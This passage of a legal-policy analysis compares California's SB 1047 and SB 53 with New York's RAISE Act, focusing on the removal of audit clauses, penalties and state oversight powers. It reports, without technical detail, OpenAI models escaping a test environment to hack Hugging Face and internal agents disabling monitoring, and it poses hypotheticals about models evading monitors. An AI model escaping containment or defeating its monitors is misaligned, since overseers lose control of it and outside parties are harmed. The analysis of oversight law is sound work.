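The bill said an auditor could not "knowingly make a material misrepresentation" in its report. It set penalties for auditors who did so, and for those who broke the other audit requirements or the agency's regulations intentionally or with reckless disregard. The penalties appear to have been capped at $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for each later one and $10 million in total for related violations.

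SB 1047 made civil penalties depend on harm for developers but not for auditors. The attorney general could have sought a civil penalty from an auditor for a recklessly prepared report on a model that had never hurt anyone, but not from a developer for failing to hire an auditor for such a model.

The penalty clause, section 22606(a)(3), also appears to contain a wrong cross-reference. It penalizes an auditor for violating paragraph (6) of section 22603(e), and for intentional or reckless violations of any other paragraph. Paragraph (6) is the developer's duty to publish the report, which an auditor cannot violate. The ban on misrepresentation is in paragraph (7). The drafters presumably meant (7), and may not have updated the reference when they renumbered the paragraphs.

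The mistake would have made little practical difference. Read literally, the clause includes misrepresentations under paragraph (7) among the violations that require intent or recklessness. But an auditor who knowingly misrepresents something material has almost certainly acted with intent or recklessness, so the attorney general could still have sought a penalty.

The same sentence contains another, more awkward slip. Its $50,000 cap applies to "a first violation of Section 22604", which covers computing clusters, not auditors. An auditor facing a first penalty could have argued that the bill set no amount for its case. The attorney general could have replied that the legislature obviously intended the cap to cover everyone named in the sentence. The legislature would have had time to fix the error before the first audits, but the veto made that unnecessary.

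### The final votes and who wanted a veto

The Assembly passed the final bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's amendments the next day by 30 to 9, according to BillSponsor. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters* gives the Assembly vote as 41 to 9, which does not match the official count.

Opposition had grown even as Wiener softened the bill. The Senate had passed a stricter version 32 to 1 in May. In the Assembly, the Judiciary Committee approved the bill 9 to 1 in July, and the Appropriations Committee approved it 11 to 3 in August.

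Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, cautiously supported it. The Chamber of Commerce was among the groups that urged Newsom to veto it. The bill's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

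### Newsom's veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's coverage and its evidence base. He did not mention audits. The only part of the bill's oversight system that he named was the Board of Frontier Models, which he described as "a state entity" and did not criticize.

Newsom's main complaint was that the bill selected models by the cost and amount of computation needed to develop them. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. The complaint had some force, because the bill's $100 million minimum training cost meant that a company that built a dangerous biology model for $5 million would have needed no protocol or audit. But this is an argument for covering some small models as well, and the veto left the large ones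 uncovered too.

He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system operated in high-risk environments, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. Judging risk by use makes sense for software that screens loan applicants or reads medical scans, but it works less well for the harms that SB 1047 addressed. A general chatbot that can explain how to make a pathogen is dangerous even if nearly all of its users want help with their emails. The objection is relevant to audits, though, because a developer would have had to pay for one every year however harmless the uses of its model were.

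Newsom's last objection was that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". As an example of evidence-based work, he cited the US AI Safety Institute, which was then developing guidance on national security risks. The bill already required the agency's audit rules and safety guidance to be consistent with the institute's guidance. But Newsom had a point about the bill's own duties and initial thresholds, which did not depend on any such analysis.

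Despite the veto, Newsom agreed with Wiener on several points. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He thought California had a role in regulating risks to national security, and that a state law might be justified if Congress did not act. He wanted a law based on evidence, aimed at actual risks regardless of model size, and able to keep pace with the technology.

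In his veto message, Governor Newsom did not say who should check that developers followed their protocols. A later bill could have relied on a state inspector, a private auditor or published documents and still been consistent with the message. He also did not ask for audits to be dropped, so the message alone cannot explain why a later bill would leave them out.

Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", in a post quoted in TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The legislature did not override it. An override would have taken two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members, and the bill had received enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly. Instead of signing the bill, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and other researchers to help California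 develop workable safeguards.

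## SB 53: published safety frameworks in place of audits

The researchers Governor Newsom turned to after the veto became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Fei-Fei Li led it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group took public comments on a draft in March 2025 and released its final report on 17 June. Three weeks later, Senator Wiener amended his pending bill, SB 53, to put some of the recommendations into law.

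### What the working group recommended

The group endorsed no particular bill. It mainly proposed that developers disclose the risks they find, what they do about them, and how the two are connected, citing the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. It also recommended an incident-reporting system, compulsory for developers and open to users, and suggested that lawmakers consider wider protection for whistleblowers. Existing laws often protect only people who report violations of the law, and a company that breaks its own safety policy may not be doing anything illegal.

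The group did not think disclosure was enough. In a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted in its July analysis of SB 53, the group argued that developers can disclose only what they know, and that they cannot fully understand the risks of such a new technology by themselves. It therefore called third-party risk assessment "essential". Thousands of outsiders are willing to evaluate models, many more than a company could hire, and their varied backgrounds help them notice different problems. They also have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

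This is mainly an argument for having many independent people evaluate models, and a weaker one for an auditor whom the developer hires. The group distinguished third parties from "second-party contractors", and a paid auditor has the kind of commercial tie that it wanted evaluators to avoid. Commenters on the draft also warned that third-party evaluation was immature and lacked standards, and that evaluators had trouble getting access to models.

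### The audit clause of July 2025

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May 2025. The July amendments required large developers to publish a safety protocol, publish a transparency report with each new model, and report serious incidents to the attorney general, but did not require an audit. New York's RAISE Act, which that state's legislature had recently passed, did require one, and the Assembly committee's staff called this arguably the most significant difference between the two bills.

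Wiener agreed to add an audit clause, and the committee approved the bill with its amendments on 16 July. From 1 January 2030, a large developer would have had to retain an independent auditor every year to answer two questions:

1. Had the developer substantially complied with its own protocol during the previous year, and if not, where had it failed?
2. Was any part of the protocol too unclear for the auditor to tell whether the developer had complied?

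The second question, whether a protocol was clear enough to check, was a sensible addition to a law under which developers write their own rules. If a protocol promised "appropriate" testing for cyberattack risks, almost any amount of testing would comply, but the auditor could at least have reported that the promise was impossible to check.

The auditor would have had access to everything the developer produced to comply with the law and to any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The audit team would have needed at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the safety of AI models, whereas SB 1047 set no qualifications in its text. But the results would have been much less public than under SB 1047. The auditor would have sent the attorney general a high-level summary within 30 days, and the developer would have kept the full report for five years. The attorney general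 could have passed the summary to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but the public would have seen only a yearly report, which could have revealed failed audits without naming the companies.

The committee defended the clause mainly with two arguments. It compared a developer that assesses itself to a student who grades his own exam, and it cited the working group's motto, "trust but verify," to argue that someone had to verify. It answered the objection that there were too few competent auditors by saying that the 2030 start gave the market four years to grow and that creating demand for a useful service is a proper job of government. This answer is reasonable, but auditors would have had no guaranteed customers until the requirement took effect, so the market might still have been small in 2029.

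### Why the clause disappeared

Amendments of 5 September removed the clause after seven weeks. The committee's September analysis listed the removal first among thirteen changes that had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The analysis did not name anyone who had asked for the removal, but it noted that the clause had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

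The pressure most likely came from trade associations. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet all opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. Their letter of 12 July predated the audit clause. In the parts of their later letter that the committee reprinted, they thanked Wiener for recent improvements and complained about penalties, trade secrets and whistleblowers, but did not discuss audits. TechNet did object to the audit in the Illinois bill the following year, so it may well have objected privately to California's, but the public record does not settle the matter.

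Anthropic supported the narrower bill. In its letter to the committee, it argued that disclosure requirements themselves put "trust but verify" into practice, and contrasted them with SB 1047's technical mandates. In July, the committee had used the same phrase to argue for auditors.

Other changes since July also took away information that an outsider could have used to check a developer.

| Subject | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
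|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| What a transparency report must tell about outside evaluators | Their results, their independence, how much access they had, and any limits on what they could disclose | The extent to which they were involved |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| A model crossing one of the developer's danger thresholds for the first time | Reported to the attorney general | No incident report required |
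| Theft of model weights | Reported in every case | Reported if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected by the new law |

The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on 12 September and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan, a bill-tracking service. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

### What developers must publish and report

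The enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

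| Document | Who must produce it | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Reviewed at least once a year |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | The public | At or before each release |
| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
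| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| Notice of imminent danger to life | All frontier developers | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours after discovery |

A large developer's framework must describe how it "approaches" ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights and the use of third parties to assess risks. A company could probably meet the third-party requirement by writing that it hires outside testers when it considers them useful. But it must also follow its framework, and the state can seek a penalty if it doesn't, even if the violation caused no harm or imminent danger, unlike under the final SB 1047.

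Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. If an outside firm had three days with an unfinished version of a model and had to agree not to publish its findings, the July draft would have required the developer to disclose all of this. Under the enacted law, the developer could perhaps write only that an outside firm tested the model before release.

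A developer may redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the redacted material for five years. The law does not expressly give the attorney general a right to read that material, which SB 1047 would have granted.

**Incidents.** The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

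- unauthorized access to, modification of or theft of model weights that causes death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

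Only the last of these lets the state hear about a problem before somebody is hurt.

**False statements.** No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its framework. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances.

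**Whistleblowers.** SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not prevent them from reporting, or punish them for reporting, a reasonable belief that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or that it has broken the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows in court that whistleblowing contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Other employees are still covered by California's general whistleblower law.

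### What the state may do with the documents

The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers and may review those from members of the public. It can share incident reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027 it must produce a yearly report with anonymized totals.

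The office has less to do with the summaries of internal risk. The law requires it to keep them secure and show them only to staff who need them, but not to review them. The provision on passing reports to other bodies does not mention the summaries either. If a summary described a model that repeatedly got around its monitoring, SB 53 would give an official who read it no power to ask for the test logs, send an expert to the company or order the company to stop using the model.

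The attorney general receives employees' reports and publishes anonymized totals from them. The public records law does not cover these reports, the incident reports or the internal-use summaries, so journalists cannot use it to obtain them.

The attorney general is also the only person who can sue for civil penalties under the law's disclosure rules. Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large frontier developer risks a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The section sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers, although they too must report incidents and avoid false statements.

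The July draft set a maximum penalty of $10 million, for repeated and knowing violations that endangered life. It capped the penalty for an accidental and harmless violation, such as a late report, at $10,000, and a developer could avoid a first penalty by fixing the problem within 30 days. The enacted law lowers the maximum to $1 million but applies that cap to late paperwork too, and it has no grace period. Trade groups complained about this in September. A court would presumably not impose anything near $1 million for a late web page, because the penalty must reflect the severity of the violation.

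### Whether a ban on lying can replace an examiner

The argument for SB 53's design is that the state does not need to inspect a company if it can penalize lying. A developer has to put its safety practices in writing, follow them and tell the truth about them, and its safety staff can report it if it does not. Those employees work there all year and may know things that a visiting auditor would miss. The state does not have to hire experts or wait for an auditing industry to mature. Anthropic also argued that without such a law, developers might be tempted to cut their safety and disclosure programs to compete.

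The penalties are small compared with what a company might gain from a violation. For example, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could skip a promised two-week test to launch on time, then claim to have run it.

- Revenue in two weeks: $20 billion × 2/52 ≈ $769 million.
- If 5 percent of that depends on the launch: about $38 million.
- Penalties for a broken framework and a false statement: up to $2 million.

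The penalties would not deter this company even if it were certain to get caught. Damage to its reputation might, as might other lawsuits, since SB 53 leaves remedies under existing law in place. But these also depend on someone discovering the violation, and SB 53 does not assign anyone to look for violations.

Honest mistakes are probably a bigger problem than lies. If a developer's staff design a weak test and sincerely report that a model is safe, the good-faith exception is likely to protect the company, and no one inside would know there was anything to blow the whistle on. A competent outsider with access to the test might notice the flaw. US public companies can be liable for false financial statements, but the law still requires them to hire auditors, partly because accounts can be wrong without anybody lying.

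Publishing more detail would help only up to a point. The trade associations compared publishing a detailed account of a developer's security to a bank putting the locations of its cameras online. This is a fair objection to publishing such details, but not to showing them to an auditor in confidence. Without an auditor, nobody outside the company checks the details that are too sensitive to publish.

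The audit that legislators removed would have fixed only some of this. It would not have begun until 2030, and it would have checked only compliance, so a weak test would have passed if the protocol allowed it. California therefore gave up little immediate protection in September 2025, but it lost the only provision that would eventually have required an outsider to compare every large developer's promises with its records. The legislature returned to the subject in 2026 with laws on who may audit AI.

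### The law since January 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Developers publish their frameworks on their own websites and do not file them with the state, and the law creates no official register of who has complied. For the best-known companies, the law mostly made an existing practice mandatory. Anthropic had told the committee that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already published similar documents voluntarily.

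The first public dispute came within six weeks, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said this rating triggered special safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place before release (Fortune, 2026).

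OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It argued that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to act autonomously for long periods, and that it had explained this in the safety report published with the model. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law required so little. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law, and the magazine described an investigation only as a possibility.

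Disclosure partly worked here, because a small group with no access to OpenAI found an apparent inconsistency by comparing public documents. But the group could not establish which safeguards OpenAI had used or what the company had meant by the disputed passage, and OpenAI could offer its own interpretation in the same report that announced the release. The abandoned audit clause would have required an auditor to look for unclear wording of this kind, but not until 2030.

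Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) described Attorney General Rob Bonta's plans to recruit an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. In 2026 he told Reuters about a program on AI oversight and accountability, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. These plans could give his office some of the expertise that SB 53 does not provide.

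A much more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Bonta later stressed that Hugging Face had noticed the attack before OpenAI did, according to AWP's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*. SB 53's reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its models badly can meet the deadline and still report long after the incident occurred.

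It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The remaining category covers models that deceive their developers, and lawyers could argue over whether escaping from a test environment is deception and whether the episode showed materially increased catastrophic risk. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked for an amendment that would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information. This suggests that OpenAI also considered the existing law inadequate for such cases.

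Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI around the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The subpoena shows that California can make a developer hand over information, but it came more than two months after the attack.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Attorney General Bonta's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the legal grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both of which apply to far more than AI. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI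 to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines of up to $1 million per violation, which may be one reason he relied on older laws. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

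More than ten months after California's transparency law took effect, Bonta also alleged that the true extent of OpenAI's violations was unknown because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". He cited OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as the Associated Press reported. That behavior is closer to SB 53's fourth kind of incident than the Hugging Face attack is, and OpenAI may have reported it to the Office of Emergency Services. Any such report is confidential, and the office's first annual summary in 2027 may count the incident but will not name the company.

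## The RAISE Act: an office in New York's financial regulator

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, also required a yearly outside audit at first, but it lost that requirement earlier and more quietly than SB 53 did. State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the bill on 27 March 2025, and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored it in the other house. Both houses passed an amended version on 12 June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December only after legislators agreed to replace nearly all of it, and she signed the replacement, a chapter amendment, on 27 March 2026. The final law takes most of its duties for developers from SB 53. It also creates a dedicated office to administer them, which California lacks, inside the department that regulates New York's banks and insurers.

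### Three versions of the bill

The first print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) resembled SB 1047. A large developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions, put appropriate safeguards in place and hire an auditor every year. The bill would also have barred it from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from crimes that a model committed largely by itself.

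The New York State Senate's June 2025 text, which both houses passed, kept the ban and dropped the auditor requirement. The legislature's chapter amendment repealed that text and replaced it with one based on California's definitions.

| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Rewritten, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | Required | None | None |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes, including contractors | None | None |
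| Deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk | Banned | Banned | No ban |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on compute for frontier models, including over $5 million on one of them | Over $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | A model above 10^26 operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Severe harm | 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion | The same | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion, in one incident |
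| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of total training compute cost | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | To the attorney general | To the attorney general and the state's homeland security division | To the new office |
| Officials' right to read the unredacted protocol or framework | On request | On request, except what federal law protects | None stated |
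| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The headline figures understate the cuts in penalties. Under the bill as introduced, a developer that had spent $1 billion on training compute would have risked a penalty of up to $50 million (5% × $1 billion) for a first violation. The passed bill lowered the maximum to $10 million, and the final law lowered it to $1 million.

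### When the audit clause disappeared

Under the first print, a large developer would have needed an auditor from the day the law took effect, or from 90 days after it first qualified as one, if that was later. The clause copied SB 1047's audit report requirements almost word for word, including the rules on who could read the report. But Gounardes left out SB 1047's controls on auditors. New York would have had no regulations for them and no penalties for dishonest reports. It would only have required them to follow "best practices", and the field had few of these.

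The Senate amended the bill twice before the vote, and the reprinted versions had A and B added to the bill number. The audit clause is in the A print but not the B print. The chapter amendment repeals the law "as proposed in" bills S. 6953-B and A. 6453-B, which shows that Hochul signed the B print. Legislators therefore removed the audit clause themselves before they passed the bill in June 2025, six months before Hochul signed it.

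Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's guide to the amendment, gives a different account. It says that the original Act required an annual audit and that the amended law "dropped this audit requirement entirely". It also says the original Act had a section on whistleblowers and a definition of large developer that included the $5 million minimum for one model. All three provisions are in the A print but not the B print, so Cooley's lawyers most likely worked from the wrong one.

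Staff of California's Assembly privacy committee seem to have made the same mistake in July 2025, when they contrasted SB 53 with New York's audit clause. The bill New York had just passed had no such clause, so California was ahead of New York on this point during the seven weeks when SB 53 had one.

The B print also drops a less conspicuous provision. Earlier prints made developers state the protocol's requirements in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. The B print instead requires a protocol that will "enable" the developer or a third party to comply with the law. That wording is hard to interpret, and it no longer clearly requires promises that an outsider can check. Auditors would have been the main users of this detail, but the attorney general, journalists and rival companies could have used it too.

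The bill's text does not explain these deletions. By removing both the audit and the whistleblower section, the sponsors gave up two of the most likely ways for outsiders to learn that a company had broken a promise.

### What the state could have done under the passed bill

Even without an auditor, the bill that passed in June 2025 was much stricter than SB 53. It would have banned deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and SB 53 has no comparable ban. Deploying included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, testing and legal compliance, so the ban would have covered a dangerous model that a company used only internally. The attorney general could have sought a penalty or a court order.

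The passed bill also covered some models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and can get similar abilities for much less money. It treated such a model as a frontier model if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. This partly addressed Newsom's objection to SB 1047 about smaller models.

The bill's list of reportable incidents was also longer than the final law's. It included theft of model weights, the critical failure of a safety control, and a model acting by itself in ways no user had asked for, as long as the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. If the bill had been in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack to New York within 72 hours. The final law keeps that deadline but applies it to far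 fewer events. It uses California's four kinds of critical safety incident, so New York officials would face the same doubt as California's about whether the attack counts.

The bill gave no state official the job of looking for violations. It required developers to send the attorney general and the homeland security division a redacted protocol, and officials could ask for a fuller copy. Developers also had to keep records of their tests detailed enough for others to repeat them, but the bill gave officials no express right to see those records. The attorney general would probably have learned of an unreasonable risk only through an incident report, a leak or a lawsuit.

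The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill would have given the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide what an unreasonable risk was, and that companies would have had to comply too quickly. The complaint about timing was fair, since 90 days is not long to write a protocol and build safeguards around it. The complaint about discretion overlooks that a judge would have had to agree with the attorney general before a developer paid anything or withdrew a model. Even so, a developer planning a release could not have known in advance which risks a court would consider unreasonable.

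### Why Hochul signed only on condition of amendments

Governors of New York have unusual control over bills after they pass. According to MultiState, a government relations firm, legislators traditionally wait for the governor to request a bill before sending it to her, and she can leave a controversial one until the end of the year. She can also negotiate changes with the sponsors and legislative leaders, who then pass them as a chapter amendment. The sponsors have a strong reason to agree, because she may otherwise veto the bill. In December 2023, Hochul vetoed a ban on non-compete agreements that legislators had passed in June.

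According to City & State (2025), Hochul opened the negotiations on the RAISE Act with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, and legislators won a handful of additions. When she signed the bill on 19 December, she wrote in a memorandum (listed on BillTrack50 as Approval Memo 76) that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). The agreed changes would include requirements to publish frameworks "with standardized criteria".

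She had a point about the wording, since the passed bill relied on "reasonable protections", "appropriate safeguards" and "unreasonable risk" without defining any of them. But the rewrite made the law more specific about which subjects a developer must write about, not about how safe a model must be. It also removed the only provision that required a model to be safe.

Hochul also wanted New York's law to match California's. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) quotes her welcoming "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", a week after President Trump signed an order against state AI laws. A common standard is cheaper for companies and harder for opponents to attack as a patchwork. Lobbying may also have mattered. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Gounardes' office called the signing a victory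 "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". That description was generous, since the sponsors had just agreed to repeal the law's central ban.

Hochul could not sign the bill provisionally, so the June text became law in December, and she had to trust legislators to replace it. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), legislators introduced the chapter amendment on 6 January, the second house passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

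The June text was due to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law. Read literally, the text banned the deployment of unreasonably risky frontier models in New York for eight days, until the amendment moved the start of the law to 1 January 2027. The attorney general would have had little time to enforce the ban.

### Where New York's text goes beyond California's

The chapter amendment copies SB 53's publication and reporting duties. Most of the differences concern what the state learns and when:

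- A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has.
- A large developer's framework must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten listed topics. In California it must describe how it "approaches" them. A court might find a vague framework inadequate more easily under New York's wording.
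- A large developer that wants to send its internal risk summaries less often than every three months needs the office's agreement. In California the developer sets the alternative schedule.
- New York's office may pass these summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. SB 53 has no such provision for the summaries.
- A later violation can cost up to $3 million, three times California's maximum.

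New York's whistleblower protections are weaker than California's. Hochul's rewrite copied most of SB 53 but left out its protections for safety staff, so employees in New York must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

### What the office receives

The Act puts the office under the superintendent of financial services. Cooley's lawyers point out that the Department of Financial Services is an active regulator and already handles reports of cyber incidents from financial companies. Its staff therefore have experience with urgent and confidential reports, but not with frontier models.

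Besides incident reports and risk summaries, the office receives a **disclosure statement** from each large frontier developer. The statement lists the company's names, addresses and owners, and three people officials can contact. A company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes hands.

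A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of the company or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded developer must list only owners of 50 percent or more, so it will often have none to list. New York will learn a good deal from this document about who controls private developers, but nothing about the safety of their models.

The statement is a little like a license in that a company must file it to operate, but the office has no express power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous or to withdraw a registration after an accident. After notice and a hearing, it can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or false. That comes to $365,000 a year, or less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register.

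Large developers pay the cost of administering the Act, which the department divides among them in "pro rata" shares, a term the Act does not define. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed, while California has no such list.

### Whether the office can inspect a developer

The Act does not expressly give the office power to inspect a developer's premises, demand documents from a particular company, interview its staff or test its models. The department's examiners can go through a bank's records under laws on financial companies, but the RAISE Act is part of the state's General Business Law and does not extend those powers to AI developers.

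The company's disclosure statement must include a contact responsible for receiving inquiries from the office and other government bodies. The Act does not oblige the company to answer them, although a misleading answer about catastrophic risk could violate the ban on false statements.

If a developer mentioned in a quarterly summary that a model had twice disabled the software monitoring it, officials could call the developer's contact, ask what had happened and send the summary to the attorney general. They could not require the developer to hand over the logs of the two episodes or to stop using the model.

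The attorney general handles most of the enforcement. Only she can sue a large frontier developer for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. The office sees the confidential filings first and decides whether to share them, so she may depend on its judgment about what is worth pursuing. The June 2025 bill gave her some powers that the Act does not, including the express right to ask a court for an order and the right to read an unredacted protocol. The Act preserves remedies under other laws, which she may be able to use, as California's attorney general did when he sued OpenAI.

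Journalists are unlikely to see the confidential filings. The Act exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and it evidently means to exempt the internal risk summaries too. But the exemption refers to summaries submitted under section 1421, while developers submit them under section 1422. A requester could try to use this mismatch to obtain the summaries, but a court would probably treat it as a drafting error, and trade secret rules might block the request anyway.

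### What the office could add by regulation

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the department's rulemaking authority broad, and this authority could change the office more than any other part of the Act. Section 1429 lets the department adopt regulations to implement the law "as needed" and "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The examples are information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and the submission of frameworks to the office.

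A company seems unlikely to succeed in arguing that the office may consider a requirement but not impose it. The same section authorizes the office to adopt rules, and there would be little reason to list things for it to consider if it could never act on them.

Within these limits, the office could still learn much more than it does now. It could require every developer that reports an incident to follow up with an account of the cause and the relevant records. It could also require developers to file the full reports of any outside evaluators they use, not only the summaries they publish. These rules would take time to adopt, and because they would apply to every developer in the same position, officials could not use them to pursue a sudden suspicion about one company.

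An audit requirement would be harder to justify, because making developers hire an auditor and open their records to it would create a new duty that legislators had considered and deleted. Its defenders could respond that the list in section 1429 is not exhaustive and that an auditor's report is a form of reporting. But New York's courts are wary of agencies imposing rules that the legislature has considered and not enacted. A developer challenging an audit rule would surely cite *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), in which the state's highest court struck down a health council's public smoking ban, partly because the legislature had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on one.

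The office might partly achieve this another way. Each framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the office could require more detail about those assessors' access, independence and findings. That would let readers compare developers that invited serious outside scrutiny with those that did not, though it would not force any developer to invite it.

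### The office up to December 2026

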